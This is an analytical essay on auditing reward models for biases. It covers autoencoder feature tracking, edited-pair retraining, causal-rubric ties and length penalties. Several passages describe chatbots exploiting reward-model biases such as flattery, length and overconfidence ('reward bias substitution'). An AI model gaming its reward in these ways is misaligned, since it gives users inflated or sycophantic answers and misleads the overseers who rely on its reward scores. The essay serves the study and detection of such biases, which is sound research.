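Several commenters questioned how far the results apply to other reward models. One thought the features looked very superficial, since a good reward model would not penalise URLs in general, and wondered whether autoencoders can find only simple features or whether the reward model really was that crude. A second guessed that the model was crude, and would be very surprised if ChatGPT's reward model had the same faults. Riggs thought the URL penalties came partly from flaws in the dataset and partly from the reward model being poor at telling preferred completions from rejected ones. Even on pairs the GPT-J model had seen in training, its scores for preferred and rejected completions differed by only 1.36 points on average.

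A third commenter traced some of the faults to the data by counting phrases in the training set:

| Phrase | Only in the preferred completion | Only in the rejected completion |
|---|---|---|
| "https://" | 199 | 940 |
| "I don't know" | 165 | 230 |

A reward model whose only input was which of two completions contained a URL would fit these data best by scoring that completion ln(940/199) ≈ 1.55 points lower. For "I don't know", the best-fitting penalty would be ln(230/165) ≈ 0.33. These data therefore gave the model some incentive to learn both penalties. The counts do not show that annotators disliked URLs themselves, because the completions that contained them may have been worse in other ways.

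The same commenter was more interested in the 199 pairs in which people preferred the completion with the URL. The reward model might get these wrong, the URL features might be inactive there, or other features might outweigh them. In the last two cases, the model would be scoring URLs more subtly than the hand-written examples suggest. Looking at the features in those pairs would be a good way to find out, but the discussion contains no such test.

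The hand-written examples were also unusual. All had fewer than 100 tokens and a single exchange, and a chatbot would hardly ever thank itself and reply "No problem!" in the middle of an answer. The commenter suggested that the reward model might be reasonable on completions like those it was trained on and fail only on strange ones. Riggs agreed that this probably explained the thank-you case and believed, without having checked, that the phrase never occurred in the dataset's completions. The objection is weaker for "I stand corrected", which a chatbot could easily write and which training could make more common.

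The most practical objection came from a commenter who doubted that autoencoders would find biases better than the method developers already use. Developers read high-scoring completions, notice what they have in common, and add it to other completions to see whether the score rises. Riggs did not compare the two methods, but argued that features could improve on the existing one if auditors used them to find out why one completion scores unjustifiably higher than another. Auditors would compare the features active in each completion, and include some control texts because certain features are active on almost everything.

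Researchers have since also used sparse autoencoders to detect unstable preferences, in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), and to describe what preference data contain, in *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026). In the automated search for biases in the Skywork reward model, a language model's proposals worked better than early attempts with autoencoders, which supports the commenter's view about how to find biases. This result leaves open whether autoencoder features can help auditors check an edit once they have a bias to test.

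## Tracking features across an edit

Riggs and Brinkmann suggested that auditors check which of a reward model's internal features appear or disappear when they edit a completion. Comparing lists of active features is not enough, because a feature has a separate value at every token, the two completions usually have different numbers of tokens, and a feature that changes a lot may have no effect on the score. An auditor can combine feature values, score gradients and ablation to divide a score change among the features that seem to have produced it.

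Suppose the auditor has an original completion y, an edited version y′ and a sparse autoencoder trained on one layer of the reward model. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the reward model on both completions and record the value of every feature at every token. Write fᵢₜ(y) for the value of feature i at token t.
2. Pool each feature over the tokens to get one number per completion, for example the sum Fᵢ(y) = Σₜ fᵢₜ(y).
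3. Estimate each feature's contribution to the score change as cᵢ = [Fᵢ(y′) − Fᵢ(y)] · gᵢ, where gᵢ is the score's gradient, as in attribution patching.
4. Take the features with the largest estimates, positive or negative, and ablate each one in both completions. The amount by which the score difference shrinks is the feature's confirmed contribution.
5. Subtract the confirmed contributions from the score change and report the rest as unexplained.

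The auditor also has to read the texts that activate each important feature and decide whether the feature belongs to the attribute under test or to a collateral change.

### Completions of different lengths

Pooling is harder than it looks. Suppose a 20-token original contains one hedge and one fact, and a rewriter adds 20 tokens with two more facts and no hedge. The table shows three invented features under three pooling methods.

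| Feature | Sum | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge (2.0 on one token) | 2 → 2 | 0.10 → 0.05 | 2 → 2 |
| Fact (1.0 on one token, then on three) | 1 → 3 | 0.05 → 0.075 | 1 → 1 |
| Plain prose (0.1 on every token) | 2 → 4 | 0.1 → 0.1 | 0.1 → 0.1 |

The hedging feature's average halves after the edit, although the hedge is still there word for word. The plain-prose feature's sum doubles only because the answer is longer. The maximum does not reflect the two new facts.

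*SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is a method for finding safety-related features in reward models. It scores an answer by adding up feature activations at the tokens that end sentences, then dividing by the number of tokens in the answer. Replacing a semicolon with a full stop adds another token to the sum, so an edit to the punctuation alone could appear to strengthen whatever feature is active there.

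An auditor can avoid choosing a pooling rule by multiplying first and adding up afterwards:

cᵢ = Σₜ fᵢₜ(y′) gᵢₜ(y′) − Σₜ fᵢₜ(y) gᵢₜ(y),

where gᵢₜ is the gradient at token t. Each sum estimates what the feature is worth in one completion, so the lengths need not match. The formula can also assign a contribution to a feature whose values did not change, if the edit changed how much the score depends on it. For example, a hedge might cost more once the answer also contains a firm claim. This is a real effect of the edit, but an auditor who only looked for features that appeared or disappeared would miss it.

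Gradients are unreliable where an effect levels off. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites research in which the effect of length on reward flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens. If an edit lengthens an answer from 50 tokens to 150, a gradient measured on the longer version could be close to zero and miss most of the added length's effect on the reward. Integrated gradients reduces this error, and ablation corrects it for shortlisted features.

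Auditors can also learn from where in the text a feature changes. Most reward models come from language models that process text from left to right, so every token before the first edited word has the same features in both completions. After that point, features can differ even where the wording is identical. An auditor can line up the shared words and compare their features. In the earlier example of the casual medical answer, a feature for unreliable claims that became active on the unedited "400" would be evidence of an inferred change.

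### An invented example

An auditor wants to know whether a reward model rewards praise for the user. The original completion is "The capital of Australia is Canberra", without a full stop. The rewriter returns "Good question: the capital of Australia is Canberra, and sorry to be so brief." The score rises by 1.5, and three features have large estimates:

| Feature | Change in value | Gradient | Estimate | Confirmed by ablation |
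|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for the user | +3.0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| Full stop at the end | +2.0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.4 |
| Apology | +1.5 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| Total | | | 1.30 | 1.2 |

The three features account for 1.2 of the rise, leaving 0.3 unexplained. The unexplained part may come from activity that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, from many features too small to check, or from features that affect the score only in combination. Because features can interact, their separate contributions may not sum to their joint effect, so the auditor should also ablate all three together. Suppose this also leaves a difference of 0.3.

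An ordinary audit would report a preference of 1.5 for praise, which by the Bradley-Terry formula means people would choose the edited answer 82% of the time. The praise feature accounts for only 0.6, which corresponds to 65%. The full effect of praise could fall outside the range from 0.6 to 0.9, because the unexplained 0.3 is a net figure. For example, it could consist of +0.7 for aspects of praise that the autoencoder missed and −0.4 for the awkward ending, in which case praise would contribute 1.3.

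The auditor can now repair the pair by adding a full stop to the original and deleting the apology from the edited version. If the feature analysis is right, the score difference should fall from 1.5 to about 0.9. If it stays near 1.5, either the auditor misread the features or ablation had an effect that no edit to the text would have. This check takes only two more runs of the reward model and does not depend on the autoencoder, so it is worth doing whenever tracking reveals a collateral change that an edit can undo.

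### When the split is exact

For some reward models, an auditor can divide the score change exactly. In the usual design, the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the last token's final internal state. Suppose an autoencoder, trained on that state, rebuilds it as b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ with an error e, and let w be the weights of the scoring layer. Then

R(x, y′) − R(x, y) = Σᵢ [fᵢ(y′) − fᵢ(y)] · (w · dᵢ) + w · [e(y′) − e(y)].

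The formula is exact, and the lengths of the completions do not matter because it uses only the last token. The auditor can also calculate how much of the change passes through the error. However, Riggs and Brinkmann found that features late in the model tend to be hard to interpret. Many of them may mean little more than "this is a good answer".

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model called SARM that has an exact split at an earlier layer. They trained an autoencoder at the midpoint of a Llama 3 model, discarded all the later layers, and computed the score directly from the last token's features:

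R = Σᵢ wᵢ zᵢ,

where zᵢ is the value of feature i and wᵢ is a learned weight. The score is linear in the features, so each one contributes exactly wᵢ · [zᵢ(y′) − zᵢ(y)] to a score change, with nothing left over. Reconstruction error plays no part, because the score ignores everything the features do not capture. In the version built from the 8-billion-parameter model, at most 192 of the 65,536 features are active at once, so an auditor would never need to consider more than 384 terms for a pair. This version scored 73.6 on the RewardBench 2 benchmark, compared with 71.8 for an earlier Skywork reward model, so the design need not make a reward model less accurate.

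The split is exact, but the feature labels may still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o label each feature after reading some of the texts that activate it. It labelled feature 60427 as ethical considerations, but one of the three texts printed for that feature is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." If a rewriter added this line to an answer, an auditor might conclude that the reward model was rewarding ethics. Another feature, labelled as derogatory and offensive, is also active on a mild joke set in a bar.

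Zhang and colleagues also replaced the trained autoencoder with a random layer of the same size. The benchmark score fell to 68.4, still above ArmoRM's 66.5. This version would also split every score exactly, but into terms that probably mean nothing to a reader. It may score this well because training adjusts the layers below, which can learn to use whatever directions the random layer has. The same adjustment could change what the trained autoencoder's features respond to, so GPT-4o's descriptions rightly come from texts run through the finished reward model.

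SARM is a new reward model, so its exact split does not help an auditor who has to test an existing one. *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) also introduces a new model, so it has the same limitation. The model measures how far the last token's state points along each of 256 feature directions and passes the results through a small neural network. Because that network is not linear, the model's split is not exact. Unlike feature values, which are zero most of the time, these measurements change whenever an edit moves the state along any overlapping direction, even if the feature is inactive in both completions.

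### Features that merely accompany a high score

An auditor cannot ablate tens of thousands of features for every pair and needs some way to choose among them. SparseRM uses the 128 features that are active more often on preferred answers than on rejected ones, and the 128 with the opposite pattern. Shi and colleagues give each feature the score

sᵢ = (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻) / (hᵢ⁺ + hᵢ⁻ + C),

where hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻ are the feature's total activity on preferred and rejected answers, and C is a constant that prevents rare features from getting extreme scores. Neither method looks at a feature's effect on the reward.

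Choosing features by their activity worked well for Shi and colleagues' purpose. They used 32 features to find the training pairs that did most to teach safety, then reversed the labels on a small share of them. Reward models trained on the altered data became much worse at judging safety but hardly any worse at judging ordinary chat. The method is riskier in an audit because, as Guo and colleagues found, it often gives the wrong sign for a feature's effect.

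In the next step of SAFER, GPT-4o rates each feature's relevance to safety from 1 to 5, and Shi and colleagues keep only the features rated 5. They do this to remove patterns that distinguish preferred from rejected answers but have nothing to do with safety. An auditor looking for collateral changes needs those patterns, so this filtering would be a mistake in an audit.

GPT-4o described their top-ranked feature as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. Yet its score is +0.59. By the formula, this means the feature was more active on the preferred answers, which should be the safer ones. The feature may activate on refusals that name the harm, or the printed score may lack a minus sign. An auditor who relied on the description alone could easily misjudge what an increase in this feature meant.

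For *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions from a reinforcement-learning run and trained an autoencoder on the activity of Llama 3.1 8B as it processed them. They then selected the features that best distinguished the two groups. These features probably did not mark good reasoning, although that was the obvious interpretation because the solutions formed two neat clusters on them.

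But the groups also differed in form. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of the high-reward solutions and 69% of the low-reward ones. The median length was 1,211 words for high-reward solutions and 453 for low-reward ones. A classifier given only a solution's length, whether it had a boxed answer and whether it had closed its reasoning section reached an AUC of 0.70. (The AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random high-reward solution above a random low-reward one, so guessing gives 0.5.) Nagilla and colleagues conclude that most of the separation reflects whether a solution was finished rather than how good its reasoning was.

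That conclusion is somewhat stronger than their evidence. The AUC of 0.70 has a margin of ±0.20, and a simple classifier that used all the words in a solution reached 0.84, so the three cues do not explain everything. They also did not test individual features against the cues. The study does establish that researchers should rule out completeness before calling these features "good reasoning". A good way to do this would be to edit a finished solution by deleting the box, leave the reasoning alone, and see which features change.

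Nagilla and colleagues also tried an autoencoder trained on ordinary text, and its features did not separate the groups at all. The neat clusters from their other autoencoder probably arose because they trained it, selected its features and measured the separation on the same 2,000 solutions. An auditor would make a similar mistake by selecting the features that changed most across a hundred edited pairs and then citing the size of those changes as evidence. Selecting features on half the pairs and measuring them on the other half avoids this.

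### Why finding nothing is weak evidence

If an apology feature becomes more active across an edit, and ablating it reduces the score difference, the auditor has good evidence that something besides the intended change affected the score, even if "apology" is not quite the right name for the feature. If the auditor sees only the target feature change, that is much weaker evidence that nothing else affected the score.

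In a hypothetical example, an auditor thinks, before looking at the features, that there is a 50% chance that an edit contains a collateral change that affects the score. Tracking catches 40% of such changes and gives a false alarm on 5% of clean edits. If tracking flags an edit, the probability of such a change rises to 89%. If it doesn't, the probability falls only to 39%. Tracking would have to catch about 90% of these changes for a clean result to lower the probability to 10%.

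A catch rate as low as 40% is plausible, because autoencoders can miss most of what a model represents. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four types of autoencoder on artificial activity generated from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as researchers find in real models, three of the four types recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. Yet all four accounted for about 71% of the variance in the activity, which would normally pass as a good reconstruction.

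Almost all the recovered directions were common ones. If dictionaries for reward models have the same weakness, an auditor is more likely to notice a missing full stop than a missing reference to the national egg board. The exact percentages may not apply to real models, since the artificial directions were random and those in a language model may not be.

Even when a dictionary covers a change, it can also split the effect among so many features that auditors miss it. An apology worth 0.2 might be split among 40 narrow features worth 0.005 each, none of which would reach the shortlist. Auditors can reduce this risk by adding up the estimates for features with similar descriptions before deciding which to ablate. A small unexplained part is only weak evidence that the dictionary has captured the whole change, since two missing effects can cancel.

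Positive findings also need some care, because a feature can be readable and respond sensibly to intervention without matching a concept that the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real language models while holding parts of the autoencoders at or near their random starting values. These scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. On a test of making targeted changes to the model's behaviour, they scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones scored 0.72.

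The comparison is a weaker criticism than it seems, because one of the partly random designs still allows a lot of learning. In that design, each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, but it can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to the start. Two unrelated directions in the smaller of the two models would typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

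The random start can matter even in ordinary training. Korznikov and colleagues cite several studies from 2025 in which the features depended heavily on it, along with others in which autoencoders did poorly on practical tasks. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes a related point in its subtitle, "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility". As with rewriters, auditors can repeat the analysis with a second autoencoder trained from a different start. A collateral feature that appears in both is less likely to be an artifact of one autoencoder.

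### What ablation removes

Ablation leaves the text alone, but it can still be an ambiguous manipulation, just like setting a patient's total cholesterol. Setting a feature to zero is a precise operation on the model's internal numbers, but it can be ambiguous when the auditor describes it as "removing praise".

Suppose a reward model represents praise along a direction p and informality along a perpendicular direction q. One autoencoder learns the direction 0.8p + 0.6q, because praise in its training text was usually informal. Another, trained on different text, learns 0.8p − 0.6q. An auditor who read the texts that activate these features might call both "praise". Now suppose each feature has a value of 3, and the score rises by 0.25 per unit of praise and 0.10 per unit of informality.

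| Feature ablated | Change in praise | Change in informality | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8p + 0.6q | −2.4 | −1.8 | −0.78 |
| 0.8p − 0.6q | −2.4 | +1.8 | −0.42 |

Two auditors could both report ablating the praise feature and still get results that differ by almost a factor of two. Neither result equals the 0.60 that removing only the 2.4 units of praise would give.

The replacement value also matters. Zero is a natural choice for a feature that is usually inactive, such as one for apologies. A feature for ordinary punctuation is active in nearly every text, so setting it to zero may put the model in a state that no text would produce. An auditor could instead use the feature's value from the other completion, which is closer to what the edit did. This is simple for words that both completions share, but an added sentence has no counterpart in the original from which to copy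 a value.

In real reward models, an unwanted preference can overlap with the reward. Fein and colleagues discuss sycophancy as an example of a bias that lies along the same direction as the reward in a model's internal activity, which makes it hard to correct with simple linear interventions. Ablating a feature along this direction would lower the scores of good answers as well as flattering ones.

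Two biases can also overlap. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes a 2026 study by Beigi and colleagues in which answers that exploited a reward model's bias toward flattery occupied nearly the same region of its internal space as answers that exploited its bias toward length. A detector trained on one kind of exploit also worked on the other. If a flattering edit also makes an answer longer, an auditor might see a single group of features rise and be unable to tell whether the flattery or the length caused it.

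### A test with planted changes

No published study seems to have measured how often feature tracking catches collateral changes that researchers planted. The closest practical evidence is a brief remark by Wang and colleagues that their early attempts with autoencoders were less fruitful. They give no figures and still consider the approach viable.

The artificial preferences that Wang and colleagues planted to test their language model's proposals would not work as a test of feature tracking. They added a constant to the reward after the reward model had finished its calculation, so no internal feature could account for it. Researchers would need to plant changes that already affect the score, which they could do as follows:

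1. Choose about 20 changes that a short program can make, such as deleting the final full stop, adding "Sorry" or replacing a named source with "experts". Score many completions with and without each change to find out what it is worth.
2. Create edited pairs for some unrelated attribute from a fixed template, so that nothing else varies. Plant one of the 20 changes in half of the edited versions.
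3. Give the list of feature contributions, but not the texts, to a person or language model who does not know which pairs contain a planted change. Ask what changed besides the attribute.
4. Report the share of planted changes caught, separately for those with large and small effects on the score, and the share of false alarms on the clean pairs.

The researchers should also have a language model compare the two texts and list the differences. This takes far fewer resources than tracking features, so tracking is useful only if it catches changes that the language model misses or leaves out as trivial, as it might with triple spaces. They could also repeat the test with a partly random autoencoder to find out whether the learned features help. With 100 planted changes and a catch rate of 60%, the 95% Wilson interval would run from 50% to 69%, which is precise enough to decide how much to trust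 a clean result.

Inferred changes would be harder to plant. Researchers could train a reward model on data in which casually written medical answers are usually wrong, then edit only the tone of some new answers. But the reward model might learn to penalise a casual tone without representing accuracy, in which case tracking would have no inferred change to detect.

### Other ways to look inside

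Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain models completely by breaking them into parts. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes the change at Google DeepMind, and Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) describes Anthropic's shift to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text has gone better. Anthropic already uses these translations for monitoring but does not consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

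Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced one of these translation methods, the natural language autoencoder, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* and used it in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6. One language model turns an internal state into a written description, and another turns the description back into a state. Training makes the rebuilt state as close as possible to the original. An auditor who had such a tool for a reward model could compare the descriptions it produces for two completions and look for unintended differences, such as "the writer seems unsure of the dose". This might help with inferred changes that do not match any single feature.

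A description does not show how much of the score change it explains. To measure this, the auditor could delete the phrase about the unsure writer, rebuild the state from the shortened description and see how the score moves. But the rebuilt state would also differ from the original in other ways, so this test would have the same problem of collateral changes. The description may also be wrong, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the training does not explicitly reward faithful explanations.

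An auditor may also be able to do without a learned dictionary by following the same five steps with neurons in place of features. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) argues that a language model's own neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly, contrary to what most researchers have assumed. Neurons are part of the model, so they involve no reconstruction error and do not depend on how someone trained an autoencoder. They do not cover everything, because models also use attention to move information between tokens. Nobody has yet shown that descriptions of neurons in a reward model are accurate enough to reveal a stray apology.

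## Retraining with edited pairs and training against the reward

Developers can act on an audit by adding edited pairs to the reward model's training data, or by correcting the score directly, for example by subtracting points for length. They then train a chatbot on the new scores. An unnoticed collateral change makes an audit report wrong, but it can do more harm in training data because the reward model may learn it.

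### Retraining on biased rewrites

Counterfactual data augmentation adds edited pairs, labelled with the version that should win, to a model's training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried it on the four reward models they had compared with human judges. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given attribute, such as vagueness, asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original label. This gave the reward model many more examples in which the answer with that attribute loses. They also mixed in ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena to keep the new data from differing too much from real conversations.

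Average miscalibration, the rate of disagreement with the human majority, fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed. All of the net improvement came from vagueness, where disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points, and jargon, where it fell by 17.1. Disagreement fell by only 3.4 points for length, and it rose by 4.7 points for structure and 3.8 for sycophancy.

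With 100 pairs per attribute, the two increases could be due to chance, but there is also good reason to expect them, because before retraining the models chose lists and flattery no more often than people did. A penalty could therefore only push them away from people's choices.

### What a bundled pair teaches

Suppose every new pair is meant to teach a reward model to penalise vagueness, but the rewriter also turns prose into lists whenever it makes an answer vague. The losing answer is then always both vaguer and more list-like, so the model can fit the labels equally well by penalising lists or by penalising vagueness.

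A simple invented model shows which penalty it would learn. Let the score be a weighted sum of vagueness and list formatting, with both weights starting at zero, and let the losing answer always have 1 more unit of vagueness and 3 more units of list formatting. Each training step changes the weights in proportion to these differences, so the penalty per unit is always three times as large for lists. The score gap that training creates is then proportional to

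1 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 10,

and lists account for nine tenths of it. The more conspicuous change dominates, whatever the developer intended.

In Bharadwaj and colleagues' new pairs, the winning answer is an unedited original and the losing one is always a GPT-4o rewrite, so a reward model could learn to penalize GPT-4o's style. The Chatbot Arena comparisons counteract this, and the steady RewardBench scores suggest that any such penalty did little damage. The repeat audit could not have detected it because both answers in each audit pair are GPT-4o rewrites.

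Quirks that appear only in GPT-4o's edits for one attribute are harder to rule out. GPT-4o produced both the training edits and the audit edits, so if its vague rewrites tend to be broad and full of bullet points, a reward model that has learned to penalise those features will also pass the audit for vagueness. Repeating the audit with a different rewriter would be a fairer test.

### Pairs that separate length from content

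Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, used two kinds of edit to separate length from content. Content-fixed edits change an answer's length without changing its meaning, for example by adding or deleting filler. Length-fixed edits change the content, such as by removing a detail or making it wrong, while the length stays the same. GPT-4o-mini made about 945,000 edits to 50,000 pairs of answers, and a classifier then checked whether each edit preserved or changed the meaning as intended.

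Kim and colleagues used the content-fixed edits to look for length bias. Suppose a reward model prefers a long answer A to a short answer B. GPT-4o-mini writes A′, which should have A's content at B's length. If the reward model prefers B to A′, they call this a flip. If more than half of the comparisons for a pair flip, they attribute the original preference to length. By this test, 47.4% of the pairs showed length bias. For these pairs, they trained the reward model to prefer B to A′, and to prefer A to a version of the same length with worse content.

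The method assumes that an answer consists of content and length, that a rewriter can change either one alone, and that any preference between answers of equal length reflects content. It ignores tone, formatting and hedging. If GPT-4o-mini dropped a useful detail or wrote clumsily when it shortened A, the reward model may have preferred B for a good reason. Keeping only the edits that caused a flip makes this problem worse because it favours the most damaging edits. The classifier should catch lost details, but it discarded at most about 1% of the edits. The flip test also has no neutral edit for comparison, so it counts flips that any rewording would have caused.

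The retrained reward model stopped favouring long answers. On comparisons where people had preferred a much shorter answer, its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3%. But guessing would score 50%, and its RewardBench average was also close to that, at 50.6%. These tests give little evidence that the model started responding to content instead of length.

The chatbot results are more encouraging. Kim and colleagues trained the same 3-billion-parameter model against the old and new reward models. Under the new one, average answer length fell from 2,048 to 1,118, while the length-adjusted win rate against a reference chatbot rose from 19.0% to 37.2%. The adjustment is imperfect. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a test in which one model's adjusted win rate varied from 23% to 29% when it was instructed to write at different lengths. That six-point range is about a third of the gain here, so shorter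 answers alone probably do not explain all of the gain.

### Ties under an unrelated question

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduced Crome, a method that tries to cancel collateral changes without identifying them. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy or clarity, and rewrites answers to be better or worse on one of them. The reward model is then trained on these pairs to reward those qualities. But a clearer answer may also be longer, so the reward model could learn to reward length instead.

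Crome therefore reuses the pairs with an unrelated question and labels them as ties. Take two answers about boiling an egg, one clearer and longer than the other, and attach both to the question "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" Neither answers it, so neither should win. For a tied pair with a score difference of Δ, training minimises

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

which is smallest when Δ = 0. Suppose clarity adds a to the score and the extra length adds b. The original pair requires only that a + b be positive, which length alone could satisfy. Under the unrelated question clarity is worth nothing, so the tie pushes b towards zero and leaves a to explain the original preference.

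The argument holds only if length has the same effect whether or not an answer is relevant. A reward model could learn to check relevance first and reward length only in relevant answers, which would fit both sets of labels. Ties also teach the reward model to ignore differences other than style. If one of the egg answers is false, the reward model learns to ignore falsehoods in off-topic answers.

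Srivastava and colleagues also tried using paraphrases as ties, but a paraphrase may accidentally change the content, and its variations may not resemble those in the completions the reward model later scores. Every version trained with some kind of tie did better on average than one trained on the quality edits alone. This fits the concern that reward models learn unintended lessons from edited pairs, although the extra data may have helped in other ways.

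Crome raised RewardBench accuracy from 79.1% to 85.5% with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and the usual Bradley-Terry training. An earlier method, which also pairs questions with answers written for other questions, reached 83.5%. A version of Crome that compares two answers directly beat both alternatives on 21 of 23 alterations from reWordBench, the test of robustness to rewording.

The accompanying theorem shows that a reward model can learn the right qualities even when there are many irrelevant attributes, but it assumes that changing a quality never causes an irrelevant attribute to change. It therefore doesn't cover cases where adding detail makes an answer longer, which the ties are supposed to handle.

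### A length penalty in training

The main experiment in *Reward Bias Substitution* tested what happens when a chatbot trains against a corrected reward. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chatbot, against the same Skywork reward model in which the automated search had found a preference for triple spaces. They subtracted a length penalty from each score:

corrected reward = R(x, y) − λ × (number of tokens) / 100,

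with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. The training method was GRPO, in which the chatbot writes several answers to each prompt, here four, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. Each penalty had four runs of 600 steps with different random seeds.

They then tested general knowledge with multiple-choice questions from MMLU and open questions from TriviaQA. For TriviaQA, the chatbot also stated how likely its answer was to be right. The table shows averages over the four seeds.

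| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| AUC of confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The last row shows how well stated confidence separated correct answers from wrong ones. Training without a penalty left accuracy and confidence almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the decline. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have considered the largest penalty a success.

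The paper calls this outcome "reward bias substitution", in which training stops exploiting the corrected attribute and exploits a related one instead, in this case confidence. The proposed mechanism is plausible. Hedges take up words, and reward models tend to score them lower, so a length penalty further rewards the chatbot for dropping them. At λ = 8, deleting a 12-token hedge reduces the penalty by almost a full point.

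The evidence for the harm is stronger than the evidence for the mechanism. The gap between the chatbot's average confidence and its accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, mostly because accuracy fell by 0.15, while confidence rose by only 0.04. The researchers did not test directly whether the reward for confidence had grown. The size of the accuracy loss is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 0.29 to 0.52.

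The penalty was also large relative to the problem. Without it, training lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, although a 256-token limit during training may have restrained the growth. The smaller penalty returned answers to roughly their original length, with no statistically clear loss of accuracy. Accuracy clearly fell when the penalty pushed answers well below that length.

### When the attribution is correct

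A program can count tokens exactly, so the penalty involved no rewriter and there was no edit whose effect anyone could misattribute. The experiment therefore illustrates well how coupled attributes differ from bundled edits.

A bundled edit leads an auditor to credit a score change to the wrong attribute, a mistake that better evidence can correct. Coupling occurs when attributes tend to appear together in the texts a chatbot is likely to write. Even if an auditor knows exactly how much each extra token raises the reward model's score, removing that effect will also change whatever tends to accompany length in the chatbot's answers.

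The two problems can also compound each other. RATE's results suggest that comparisons of unedited answers can exaggerate a length bias, and a developer who relied on such a comparison might set the length penalty too high.

Coupling can be hard to predict. *Reward Bias Substitution* analyses 14,375 responses by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the post. A length penalty could therefore encourage sycophancy, even though people usually associate flattery with extra words. But in the training experiment, the penalty had no clear effect on how often the chatbot gave in when users challenged its answers.

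### What a fixed audit set cannot show

The paper distinguishes the audit distribution (the prompts and completions used to test a reward model) from the policy distribution (what the chatbot writes after training). "Policy" is the usual word for a model trained with reinforcement learning. The paper's central theorem is that no score on a fixed audit set can always distinguish a removed bias from a relocated one, even if the auditor knows the true quality of each completion in the set.

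The reason is that the result of training depends on the chatbot at the start. Under the standard training objective, the best possible policy is

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / β),

where π₀ is the starting chatbot and β controls how strongly training keeps the chatbot close to it. The proof uses a simple setting in which attributes follow bell curves and the score is a weighted sum of them. Removing a reward of c per unit of length then changes the average of any attribute j by

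−(c / β) × Cov(length, j),

where Cov is the covariance of length and j in the starting chatbot's answers.

The table below applies this formula to four starting chatbots, using invented numbers and c / β = 1. In this example, only useful detail makes an answer better, and confidence does not affect its quality.

| Covariance of length with useful detail | Covariance of length with confidence | Change in useful detail | Change in confidence | Outcome |
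|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0 | +0.4 | 0 | Bias removed |
| −0.4 | −0.6 | +0.4 | +0.6 | Better answers, but a new bias |
| +0.4 | −0.6 | −0.4 | +0.6 | Worse answers and a new bias |
| +0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 | Worse answers only |

The reward model, the correction and the audit set are the same in every row, so the audit's scores are the same too.

The theorem proves that such cases exist, but not that they are common. It also assumes that training reaches the best possible policy and that the audit set stays the same while the starting chatbot varies. An auditor who tests on the starting chatbot's own answers could measure the covariances and get some warning. Ordinary audit scores also have some predictive value. The paper cites a study of ten reward models in which benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results when the reward model picked the best of several answers, and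 0.61 with results after reinforcement learning.

### Measuring after optimisation

A second theorem states that auditors can tell the four outcomes apart by measuring quality and every other unwanted attribute, before and after the correction, in answers optimised against the reward. This follows almost directly from how the paper defines the outcomes. In practice, however, nobody can measure true quality perfectly or list every unwanted attribute. The theorem also assumes that each attribute can vary while the others stay fixed. The paper acknowledges that this often fails in real text. For example, a very short answer can contain only a limited number of exclamation marks. Entailed changes cause the same problem for edited pairs.

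*Reward Bias Substitution* recommends these checks:

- Use the corrected reward to choose the best of many answers, or in a short training run, with at least two starting models of different origins.
- Measure quality and at least length, confidence and sycophancy in the resulting answers.
- Report the spread of reward scores before and after the correction. Halving every score leaves all rankings unchanged but also halves the pressure on the chatbot.

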